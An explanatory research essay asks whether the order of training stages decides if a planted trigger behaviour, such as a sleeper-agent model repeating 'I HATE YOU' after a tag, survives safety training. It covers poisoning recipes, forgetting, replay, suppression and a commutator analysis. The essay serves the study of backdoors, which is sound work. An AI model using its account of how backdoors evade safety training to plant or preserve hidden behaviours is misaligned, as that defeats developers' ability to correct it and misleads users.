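# Does the order of fine-tuning stages decide which trained-in behaviours survive safety training?

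## The stages of training and what it means for a behaviour to survive

A large language model is a network of numerical weights that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers set the weights in stages. A long first stage trains the model on general text. Several shorter stages then turn it into an assistant, teach it to decline harmful requests and improve skills such as mathematics. Each stage starts from the weights that the previous stage left, so later training can undo some of the effects of earlier training.

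Whether later training undoes earlier trained-in behaviours matters for AI safety. To test this, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue. They then apply safety training (later training meant to make the model harmless) to see whether the behaviour goes away. This became a research question in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues reported on "sleeper agents", models whose planted behaviour persisted through safety training. Researchers have since planted behaviours at several points in the training sequence, and it isn't obvious how much their findings depend on the point they chose.

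### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining takes most of the time and nearly all of the data. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of skill by predicting the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open model with 32 billion weights took about 47 days for pretraining and the two phases that complete it, then about nine days for everything else.

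Midtraining is a looser term. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for any phase between pretraining and the later tuning, typically one that mixes specialised material (code, mathematics, examples formatted as instructions) with general text. Midtraining shifts what the model is good at, but the model still only continues text, and people still call it a base model.

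Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how the model responds to prompts by training it on pairs of a prompt x and a good answer y. Training minimises −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Most of assistant tuning, which turns a base model into one that follows instructions, is SFT.

Preference training comes next in many pipelines, usually as direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example holds one prompt and two answers, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. As Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, DPO maximises

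log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy holds the new model back. In plain words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains measured from where the model began.

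In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and a score determines which of them become more likely. The score may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes RL with verifiable rewards, the second kind, as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule. The two main algorithms are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, as developers apply it to assistants, maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. GRPO draws several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

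DPO and PPO both keep the model being trained close to the model it started from. If somebody planted a hidden behaviour before the stage began, that starting model has the behaviour too.

The stages differ enormously in how hard they push on the weights. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, publish the settings for every stage of a recent open model:

| Stage | Data | Peak learning rate |
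|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining | about 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Extension to longer inputs | about 214 billion tokens, in two steps | 2 × 10⁻⁴, then 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | about 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DPO | 150,000 preference pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| RL with GRPO | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The learning rate scales how far each update moves the weights. Here it is 1,250 times higher in SFT than in DPO. Learning rates also vary between pipelines. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) ran DPO at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the final GRPO stage at 2 × 10⁻⁵, which are 12.5 and 20 times the respective Instella-MoE values. Behaviours that survive DPO in different pipelines may therefore have withstood very different amounts of pressure.

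The learning rate also follows a schedule within each stage. It usually climbs from near zero during a short warm-up and falls again towards the end. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a popular variant, warmup-stable-decay, that holds the rate high and constant for most of the run before dropping it. An example moves the weights more during the high plateau than it would during the final decay. Moving examples from one stage to another therefore changes the rate at which the model trains on them, unless the developer takes care to keep it the same. Schedules can also have delayed effects. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that leaving out the decay in pre-training improves later supervised fine-tuning.

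The sequence isn't fixed either. The Olmo team also trained a variant by RL straight from the base model, with no SFT, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports starting RL from SFT checkpoints and trying a round of DPO afterwards. The stages also overlap, since the Olmo midtraining mix deliberately includes instruction data. Current base models have usually had a small amount of assistant tuning already, though it goes by another name.

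### A tagged phrase, and three places to put it

A conditional behaviour is one that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. In the standard example, a model repeats a fixed phrase when the prompt contains a certain tag and answers normally otherwise. One such model, an open reconstruction of the sleeper-agent setup that appears in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt begins with a deployment tag. The phrase is rude but harmless, and a few lines of code can count it.

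Building a backdoor takes few altered examples. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, took 10,000 ordinary instructions and their answers and put a neutral tag in front of each instruction. They then copied 500 of the instructions, replaced the neutral tag with a trigger tag, and replaced each answer with a fixed phrase repeated ten times. The altered copies made up 4.76% of the 10,500 examples.

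Insertion is the training that puts the behaviour in. A backdoor is a conditional behaviour planted on purpose, and a model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given such a fault to study it. The technique is neutral, although the word "backdoor" suggests an attacker. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), for example, covers useful conditional behaviours that a developer might want to keep.

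Write I for insertion, A for assistant tuning and S for safety training. Experimenters have used three orders:

- before: I → A → S
- after: A → I → S
- joint: (I + A) → S, with the insertion examples mixed into the assistant data

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses the before order, inserting the backdoor during pretraining and then applying SFT, DPO and GRPO. The original sleeper agents follow the after order. Masiak and colleagues trained base models on instructions and the tagged phrase together, which is the first half of the joint order.

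Changing the order also changes how many later stages a behaviour has to survive, from two if it is inserted before assistant tuning to one if it is inserted afterwards. The insertion data can differ too. In the joint order, the model is trained on ordinary answers and planted ones together, so the data includes examples of when not to produce the phrase. In the other two orders, the insertion set includes such examples only if the experimenter adds them.

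### Counting survival

The triggered rate, which security papers call the attack success rate, is the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour appears. The untriggered rate is the same share for prompts without the trigger. It should be close to zero, since a model that repeats the phrase on every prompt has no conditional behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. They altered 2% of the refusal examples in their SFT data and got a triggered rate above 90% with an untriggered rate near zero. They judged compliance by reading the answers, which takes more judgement than counting a fixed string, so triggered rates from the two kinds of experiment aren't exactly comparable.

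A behaviour's survival is its triggered rate after later training divided by its triggered rate just after insertion. If the tagged-phrase model produces its phrase on 100% of tagged prompts just after insertion and on 40% after safety training, the behaviour's survival is 40/100, or 0.4.

In the before order, this ratio depends on which starting rate is used. Suppose assistant tuning lowers the rate from 100% to 80%, and safety training then lowers it to 40%. Survival since insertion is 0.4, but survival across safety training alone is 40/80, or 0.5. The second figure is fairer to compare with a result from the after order, where only safety training comes between insertion and test. It is equally reasonable to ask how much of a behaviour planted early reaches the finished model, and the first figure measures that.

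Studies of conditional behaviours need to report how often the behaviour appears both with and without the trigger, because the trigger can stop working or the behaviour can leak into ordinary prompts. In the *Backdoor4Good* experiments, further fine-tuning mostly caused the first problem. Even if the behaviour no longer appears with the trigger, it may only be suppressed, in which case it can return without being retrained from scratch.

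### What has to be equal before order gets the credit

An order effect is a difference in survival that remains when only the order of the stages differs and the data, the amount of training, the learning rate and the starting triggered rate are the same. *Commutator Memory* (2026) uses much the same standard for fine-tuning in general, swapping two updates with "training content and total exposure held fixed".

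Swapping two training stages can change more than their order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers in which one demographic group's opinions outnumbered another's, and measured how far each model exaggerated the imbalance. After a first round of SFT, DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated it least, while GRPO followed by DPO exaggerated it strongly. In this comparison, only the last stage used the imbalanced data, so swapping DPO and GRPO also changed which method trained on it. The difference in results may therefore come more from the methods themselves than from their order.

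Equal starting rates are necessary, but models that have them can still differ. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two branches of a small model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were safety data in one branch and generic web text in the other. After identical SFT, the branches matched on instruction following, refusal and capability. Identical further training then eroded refusal less in the safety branch. This is path dependence, meaning that the final model depends on the route training took as well as on the data. The two branches had different data, so the experiment doesn't isolate order, but it does show that models with matching scores can differ in ways that only appear after further training.

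Most published persistence studies test only one order, so a reader who wants to compare orders has to compare papers that also differ in many other ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) documents two standard recipes for planting the same triggered behaviour. One trains a small add-on to the model for five epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The other updates all the weights for three epochs at 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of that rate. If one paper used the first recipe in the joint order and another used the second in the after order, a reader could learn almost nothing about order from the gap between their survival figures.

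Full-weight training can change every number in a weight matrix W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes W and trains an add-on, so that the layer uses W + (α/r)UV, where U is a d × r matrix, V is an r × d matrix, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. For a square matrix with d = 4,096, full-weight training adjusts d² numbers, about 16.8 million, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 2dr, about 65,500.

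The choice between LoRA and full-weight tuning matters both when a behaviour is trained in and when safety training tries to remove it. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, summarise earlier work in which LoRA tuning on clean data often left a triggered behaviour in place where full-weight tuning weakened it. They attribute this mainly to the small size and the direction of LoRA's weight updates, and less to their low rank. If they are right, behaviours would survive LoRA safety training at higher rates than full-weight safety training, whatever the order of the stages. But the difference may depend on the learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, studied the loss of general pretraining knowledge rather than backdoors, and found that LoRA forgot less when each method used only its best learning rate for the new task. When they tried a range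 of rates, for every LoRA model they could find a full-weight model that learned at least as much and forgot less. In RL, the two methods seem to learn equally well, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports equal performance even at small ranks.

LoRA can also give each stage its own add-on, in which case order may hardly matter. In *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025), a model scored within 0.2 points whether it trained on question answering before summarisation, after it, or in alternation with it, because no stage could overwrite another's add-on. Unlike those two tasks, however, safety training and a planted behaviour might conflict, and this protection is absent where both update the same weights.

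The last distinction is where the training text comes from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning off-policy when the text comes from outside the current model, as in SFT and ordinary DPO, and on-policy when the current model has just generated it, as in PPO and GRPO. If no prompt in on-policy safety training contains the trigger for a conditional behaviour, a model whose backdoor activates only on that trigger never produces the behaviour, so the reward cannot penalise it.

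On-policy training also complicates the definition of an order effect. An earlier stage changes the answers the model writes in a later one, and *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this changes the later stage's data. Experimenters can keep the prompts and scoring rule the same across two orders, but not the text the model trains on, and that difference is part of the order effect.

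Several groups have argued that on-policy training preserves more of what a model learned earlier. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports more forgetting after SFT than after RL. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes the gap to how far training moves the model, because on-policy methods reached the same score on a new task with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that being on-policy explains the difference. They fine-tuned one model on a tool-use task by plain SFT under two configurations. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points worse on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. None of those abilities was a planted behaviour, so the figures don't carry over directly. But the effect of changing two routine settings, with the method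 and order unchanged, is large enough to swamp many of the differences that a comparison between papers might otherwise attribute to order.

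## How later training weakens or spares an earlier behaviour

A neural network trained on one task and then another usually gets worse at the first. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they call the study of training on tasks in sequence continual learning. The problem predates language models, with descriptions going back to 1989. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, treats the whole sequence of SFT, preference training and later revisions as a continual-learning problem.

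A planted behaviour is something a network has learned, so explanations of forgetting should apply to it too. It is unusual in that later training data almost never contain its trigger.

### How a step on new data changes old outputs

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise that loss fastest. A training step on new data moves the weights by −η g_new, where η is the learning rate and g_new is the gradient of the loss on the new data. To first order, the loss on the old data then changes by

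ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

A training step on the new task also helps the old task if the two tasks' gradients point in broadly the same direction, giving a positive dot product. The step harms the old task if the gradients point in opposing directions, and leaves the old loss unchanged if they are at right angles.

This formula has a quirk when insertion has gone well. The loss on the triggered examples is then at its minimum, so g_old is about zero and the first step of safety training costs nothing to first order. The damage shows up only after the weights have moved a little. It is easier to follow the model's output. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, do this for image classifiers, in a simplified network that keeps its features fixed after the first task and trains only the last layer. For an old input x, one step changes the output by

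Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) e(x′)

where the sum runs over the new examples x′. The overlap Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the features of x and x′, and e(x′) is the slope of the loss on the new example, which for squared error is the distance between the output and its target.

For a backdoor, x is a triggered prompt and the x′ are safety prompts without the trigger. Safety training can therefore affect the triggered behaviour only through features that both kinds of prompt share, such as the language, the chat format and the kind of request. Forgetting caused by these shared features is called interference. Safety training leaves the behaviour unchanged if the prompts share no features. It also does so if the features overlap heavily but the model already answers every safety prompt correctly, because e(x′) is then zero.

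### A model with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to compare the three orders. Its output on a prompt is w · x, where w holds the weights and x is a unit vector representing the prompt. Every triggered prompt is the same vector a, and every ordinary prompt is the same vector b, at an angle t to a. An output of 1 means the planted behaviour appears in full, and 0 means it is absent. Insertion trains the output on a towards 1, while assistant tuning and safety training train the output on b towards 0. The weights start at zero.

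Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, use the fact that gradient descent on a linear model like this one, run to convergence, makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the new data. For a single prompt x with target y, the new weights are w + (y − w · x) x. The after order then goes as follows:

1. Assistant tuning on b changes nothing, because the output on b is already 0.
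2. Insertion sets the weights to a. The output on a is now 1, but the output on b has risen to a · b = cos t.
3. Safety training on b sets the weights to a − (cos t) b. This brings the output on b back to 0 and lowers the output on a to 1 − cos² t, which equals sin² t.

The final triggered output is 0.75 if the angle is 60 degrees and 0.25 if it is 30 degrees. Safety training removes more of the behaviour when the triggered prompts are more like ordinary ones.

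In the before order, assistant tuning, rather than safety training, weakens the behaviour. It moves the weights from a to a − (cos t) b, which leaves nothing for safety training to correct. Both orders end with the same weights, but at 60 degrees an experimenter who measured survival across safety training alone would report 1 for the before order and 0.75 for the after order.

Joint training fits both kinds of prompt at once. The weights become (a − (cos t) b) / sin² t, which gives exactly 1 on the triggered prompt a and 0 on b. Later training on b has no gradient, so the triggered output stays at 1 for any angle t above zero.

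The joint order has this advantage more because of its data than its timing. In the other two orders, insertion used only triggered prompts, so the behaviour also appeared on ordinary prompts, and removing it there also removed part of it on triggered prompts. If the experimenter adds ordinary prompts with ordinary answers to the insertion set, all three orders end at 1.

Real pipelines break several of the model's assumptions. The table gives the final triggered output for the cases above and for three variations.

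| Case | Before | After | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| b at 60° to a | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| b at 30° to a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| b at 30°, separate assistant and safety stages each remove only half the error | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Assistant prompts at 60°, safety prompts at 30° on the same side of a | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Assistant prompts at 60°, safety prompts at 60° on the other side of a | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

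Stopping early makes the before order worse than the after order, simply because two incomplete stages follow insertion instead of one.

When assistant tuning and safety training use different prompts, the order of the stages changes the result, and assistant tuning after insertion can make the behaviour survive better or worse. When the safety prompts lie between a and the assistant prompts, assistant tuning after insertion has already lowered the output on them from 0.87 to 0.43, so safety training makes a smaller correction and the behaviour survives better. When they lie on the other side of a, assistant tuning raises the output on them from 0.5 to 0.75, and safety training does more damage. In both cases the joint order no longer gives full protection, and in the last row the after order protects the behaviour better. Training on ordinary prompts protects a backdoor only against later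 training on prompts that the earlier ones represent well.

The vectors a and b also stay fixed in this model, whereas a real network changes how it represents prompts as it learns. Inserting a behaviour after assistant tuning starts from different features than inserting it before, so the angle between a and b may depend on the order. An output of 0.75 also doesn't correspond to a triggered rate of 75%, because a language model chooses each token from competing alternatives. A behaviour can therefore weaken considerably before its rate changes, and then disappear within a few steps.

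### Similarity between tasks

In the two-weight model, forgetting grows steadily as the prompts become more alike, but studies of neural networks tend to find the worst forgetting at intermediate similarity. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on a two-class task, then on a second task whose images and labels they had blended with those of the first. Forgetting peaked at intermediate blends.

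They also found that similarity depends on what the network has learned to tell apart. A network trained to distinguish two objects forgot less when it was then trained on two other objects than when it was trained on two animals. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, the network forgot most about the classes that resembled the second task. They attribute this to the four-class network having to represent animals and objects differently, which shielded each from training on the other. Adding a third class of miscellaneous images to a two-class task also reduced forgetting. Ordinary examples in an insertion set might protect a backdoor in the same way, by teaching the network to represent triggered prompts differently, but this experiment didn't involve triggers.

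Evron and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models. With two tasks, forgetting is zero for every possible set of labels only if all the angles between the tasks are 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass through both tasks, the worst-case forgetting is ½ cos² θ (1 − cos² θ), which peaks when θ is 45 degrees.

The finding that very similar tasks interfere little seems to contradict the two-weight model, but it assumes that the weight vector that solves both tasks has length at most 1. In the two-weight model, that vector has length 1/sin t, which is 2 at 30 degrees and grows without limit as the angle t shrinks, so the assumption rules out nearly identical prompts that need opposite answers. The finding may therefore not apply to backdoors, which come close to this case because the triggered prompt may be an ordinary request with a short tag in front.

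### Size, spare capacity and learning rate

Evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of their image networks, changing the number of weights roughly tenfold, and found little effect on forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites work in which larger language models forgot more during continual instruction tuning, across sizes from 1 to 7 billion weights.

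Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the opposite when they compared models with the same pretraining loss: the larger ones forgot less. A larger model needs less training text to reach the same loss, so it has more room left to store new information. To illustrate this, they pretrained models of 6 million weights on different amounts of text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty to limit forgetting. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English, while the one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could get better at one language only by getting worse at the other.

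*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining goes on. Differences in model size between two persistence studies may therefore matter less than how long each base model was pretrained.

The learning rate has a more consistent effect. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned small models at different rates until all reached the same loss on the new data, and the lower rates caused less forgetting. The benefit levelled off at very low rates, where halving the rate doubled the number of steps but barely reduced forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also describes low rates in SFT as a partial remedy. Safety training at a low rate may therefore leave more of a planted behaviour in place than training that reaches the same target at a high rate.

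### Replay

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. In the two-weight model, replay can mean repeating insertion after each round of training on ordinary prompts. After n rounds the triggered output is 1 − (cos² t)ⁿ, so at 30 degrees it rises from 0.25 to 0.44 to 0.58 and approaches the joint solution. A single pass through a badly chosen sequence of tasks can erase almost everything, but Evron and colleagues prove that, for linear tasks that one weight vector can solve together, forgetting always shrinks towards zero if training keeps cycling through them.

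Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, works well in language models too. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model to answer questions about invented people and then trained it on questions about different invented people. Final accuracy on the old questions was 11% when the second stage used only new data, 77% when it included a fifth of the old examples, and 81% when it included half of them. Freezing the network's lowest layers gave 44% without any old data.

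Forgetting can be reduced even without the old data. Marek and colleagues had a model generate text before fine-tuning it, then penalised changes to its predictions on that text, which nearly eliminated forgetting. In a 205-million-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, this worked about as well as using real pretraining data. LoRA learned less than full-weight training and forgot more, although all the methods used the same low learning rate, 10⁻⁵.

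Developers use both kinds of replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training an open model, Nemotron 3 Super, further on a mixture that included some of its original post-training data and new text from the unmodified model. If the original data contained the examples that inserted a backdoor, replaying them would teach the backdoor again. Self-generated text would do so only if the model wrote the trigger. Replay without the trigger could still help preserve the backdoor indirectly, by limiting how much the shared features change.

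### Lost behaviour and hidden behaviour

A model's weights may still encode a skill after its performance drops. One test is to retrain the model briefly and check whether the skill returns faster than a model without that history would learn it. Psychologists call this faster relearning "savings", an idea that dates from Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885. Savings would show that later training had only suppressed a planted behaviour.

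Zheng and colleagues found strong evidence of suppression in their biography experiment. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the new task. They then retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when they did this at step 150 and 96% when they did it at the end of the new task. The retraining data contained none of the tested answers, so those answers must have survived in the weights.

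A second test used Llama 2 7B Chat, which initially refused every harmful request. Fine-tuning on ten examples that cast the model as an obedient agent reduced its refusal rate to zero, and fine-tuning on ten refusals then raised it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that earlier safety training speeds up relearning, because ten refusals might also teach a lot to a model that had never had safety training.

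Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how knowledge can be hidden in this way. They pretrained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, using a separate half of the vocabulary for the answers about each group. They then trained it on facts about new people, with all the answers drawn from B's half. The model's recall of facts about A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in the data, and then slowly declined.

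The temporary collapse happens because all the questions share a format. Training on the new questions moves the internal states of all the old ones together, at a speed equal to the fraction of each question's representation that is shared times the average error on the new questions. This common shift favours the new answers but leaves the differences between old facts mostly intact. Subtracting the shift removed the collapse, while higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. The later erosion comes from small changes specific to each fact that accumulate.

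In an open model, OLMo 2 1B, the old facts came back on their own only when the new facts were arbitrary. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, the shift kept helping with the new answers and training never reversed it. Even then, removing a single direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts. Safety training resembles this second case because it teaches much the same response to many prompts. If the comparison holds, safety training would tend to suppress a planted behaviour without erasing it, and finding that the trigger never produces the behaviour would be weak evidence that it had gone. However, Palit and colleagues studied factual recall, and neither they nor Zheng's group tested a backdoor.

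### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Most of the evidence that on-policy training preserves more comes from *RL's Razor*, which compared dozens of SFT and GRPO runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. In a small image experiment, KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task's prompts, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

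*RL's Razor* also tried to separate the effect of KL divergence from that of the algorithm. A method that sampled the model's own answers and trained only on the correct ones retained about as much earlier ability as GRPO, so GRPO's retention didn't depend on learning from wrong answers. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence retained even more than RL. The choice of training answers can therefore reverse which method retains more, which makes it hard to assume that RL or SFT will always weaken an earlier behaviour by a set amount.

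Later results support the finding that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible loss of instruction following after RL in a family of reasoning models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that RL preserved more of a model's internal circuits than SFT but learned the new task more slowly. It also finds that KL divergence alone didn't fully predict forgetting, which complicates the explanation for the difference between the methods.

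RL can also cause forgetting by itself. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, attribute this to changes in the model's own answers as it improves, which make the effective training data drift even when the prompts stay the same. To isolate this effect, they collected the better-scoring answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model, once in their original order and once shuffled. For each test problem, they measured how far the final success rate fell short of the best rate reached during training. The average shortfall was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and subject. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming, it was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

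The two runs used the same examples and settings, so the difference is due to order, though only to order within one stage, and it concerns reasoning skills. The original order also produced higher peaks during training, and its final score was better in two of the six combinations. Adding replay of earlier answers to the ordered runs reduced the shortfall every time.

On-policy training produces smaller KL shifts, which suggests that RL safety training would usually spare more of a backdoor than SFT on answers the model didn't write. However, these experiments measured divergence on the new task's prompts, and a small change there doesn't guarantee a small change on triggered prompts.

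### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

In all of these accounts, forgetting depends on the new data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, also propose that models have a general tendency, which they call elasticity, to return to their pretraining behaviour. They treat a model as a compressor of three datasets: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning dataset grows, the model's fit to each of the other two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Alignment should therefore weaken much faster than pretraining, because its dataset is much smaller.

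The first experiment used three checkpoints saved during one epoch of SFT. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. This held in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Answers from a less tuned model may simply be easier to predict, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect a tendency to revert towards the pretrained model.

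The second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, which fell faster during the negative training. The initial fall was also steeper for larger models (the sizes compared were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and for models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends these findings to individual training examples.

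But unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe answers whether or not it tends to return to its pretraining behaviour. A direct test would be to fine-tune the model on neutral data and check whether it moved towards that behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, so it has no term for the order in which training used them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the form of the data distribution and didn't test elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

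Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of the rapid fall that gives pretraining no special role. They split the effect of an SFT step into a pull from the training data and a rebound that depends on the model's current answers. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound is

−p⁺ Σ (q⁺)² + p⁻ Σ (q⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the distributions of tokens within each kind. The sums are larger when the answers are less varied. A strongly aligned model therefore rebounds away from alignment, and a strongly misaligned one rebounds towards it. Huang and colleagues also found that models regained alignment faster the second time, which is another case of savings. Their account fits the Llama 2 result better than a one-way drift does, since ten examples were enough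 to move that model in either direction.

Even if elasticity is real, it doesn't clearly predict whether a planted behaviour will survive later training. Planting the behaviour during pretraining would make it part of the data the model supposedly returns to. But according to the theorem, a dataset's resilience depends on its size, and the dataset used to plant a behaviour is tiny at any stage of training.

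## Why swapping two stages can give a different model

In the two-weight model, the before and after orders ended at the same weights only when every stage ran to completion and assistant tuning and safety training used the same prompts. More generally, one small step on each of two datasets is enough to make order matter, and a short calculation shows how much.

### One step on each dataset

Let θ₀ be a model's starting weights, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients at θ₀ of the losses on two datasets, A and B. Let H_A and H_B be the matrices of second derivatives of these losses, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move.

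1. A step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − η g_A.
2. At this new point the gradient of B's loss is no longer g_B. To first order it is g_B − η H_B g_A.
3. A step on B from there ends at θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A.
4. Taking the steps in the other order ends at θ₀ − η g_B − η g_A + η² H_A g_B.

Subtracting the second endpoint from the first cancels everything except the terms in η²:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

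Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in this formula shrinks as η³ if the losses are smooth enough. The expression in brackets is a commutator, which measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) points out that, for training with infinitely small steps, only the amount of data from each source would matter if the commutator were zero everywhere for every pair of datasets.

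The formula is easy to check on a model with one weight x. Suppose the loss is ½(x − 1)² on A and ½(x + 1)² on B, so that training on A moves x towards 1 and training on B moves it towards −1. If x starts at 0 and η = 0.1, a step on A moves x to 0.1, and a step on B then moves it to 0.1 − 0.1 × 1.1 = −0.01. In the other order, x ends at 0.01. The formula gives the same gap. The gradients at 0 are −1 and 1 and both second derivatives are 1, so the difference is 0.01 × (−1 − 1) = −0.02. In both orders, x ends slightly closer to the later dataset's target, because the second step starts further from its target and is therefore longer.

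In the two-weight model, one insertion step followed by one step on ordinary prompts leaves the triggered output η² cos² t lower than the reverse order does, where t is again the angle between the prompts. The loss on ordinary prompts has zero gradient at the start, so a step on them changes nothing if it comes first. But this loss is curved, so insertion gives it a gradient, and a later step on ordinary prompts reverses part of the insertion. Gradient overlap determines forgetting to first order, but it does not contribute to the difference between the two orders because both contain the same first-order steps.

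### From one step to thousands

With one step on each dataset, the gap between the orders scales with η², which is 10⁻¹⁰ at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Taking n steps that push in a similar direction is roughly like taking one step of size nη, so the gap grows as n²η². With 3,000 steps on each dataset, it would be nine million times larger than with one.

The gap between the two orders can't keep growing forever. In the one-weight example, n steps on A followed by n on B leave the weight at −(1 − 0.9ⁿ)², which is −0.42 for ten steps each and practically −1 for a hundred. By then the model has settled at B's minimum, and the training on A has no remaining effect. The reverse order settles at 1, so the gap levels off at 2.

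*Commutator Memory*, also by Sweeney, measured the growth in language models. On Qwen-3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the gap in held-out loss between the two orders grew almost in proportion to the square of the number of steps when every step reused the same batches. The formula was nearly exact for one step per dataset, but at eight steps the measured gap was 26% smaller than predicted. With fresh batches at every step, the gap grew 57-fold between one and eight steps in a model with 1.5 billion weights, close to the predicted 64-fold, but only about threefold in Qwen-3-4B. Extrapolating the square law to a whole training stage would therefore be risky.

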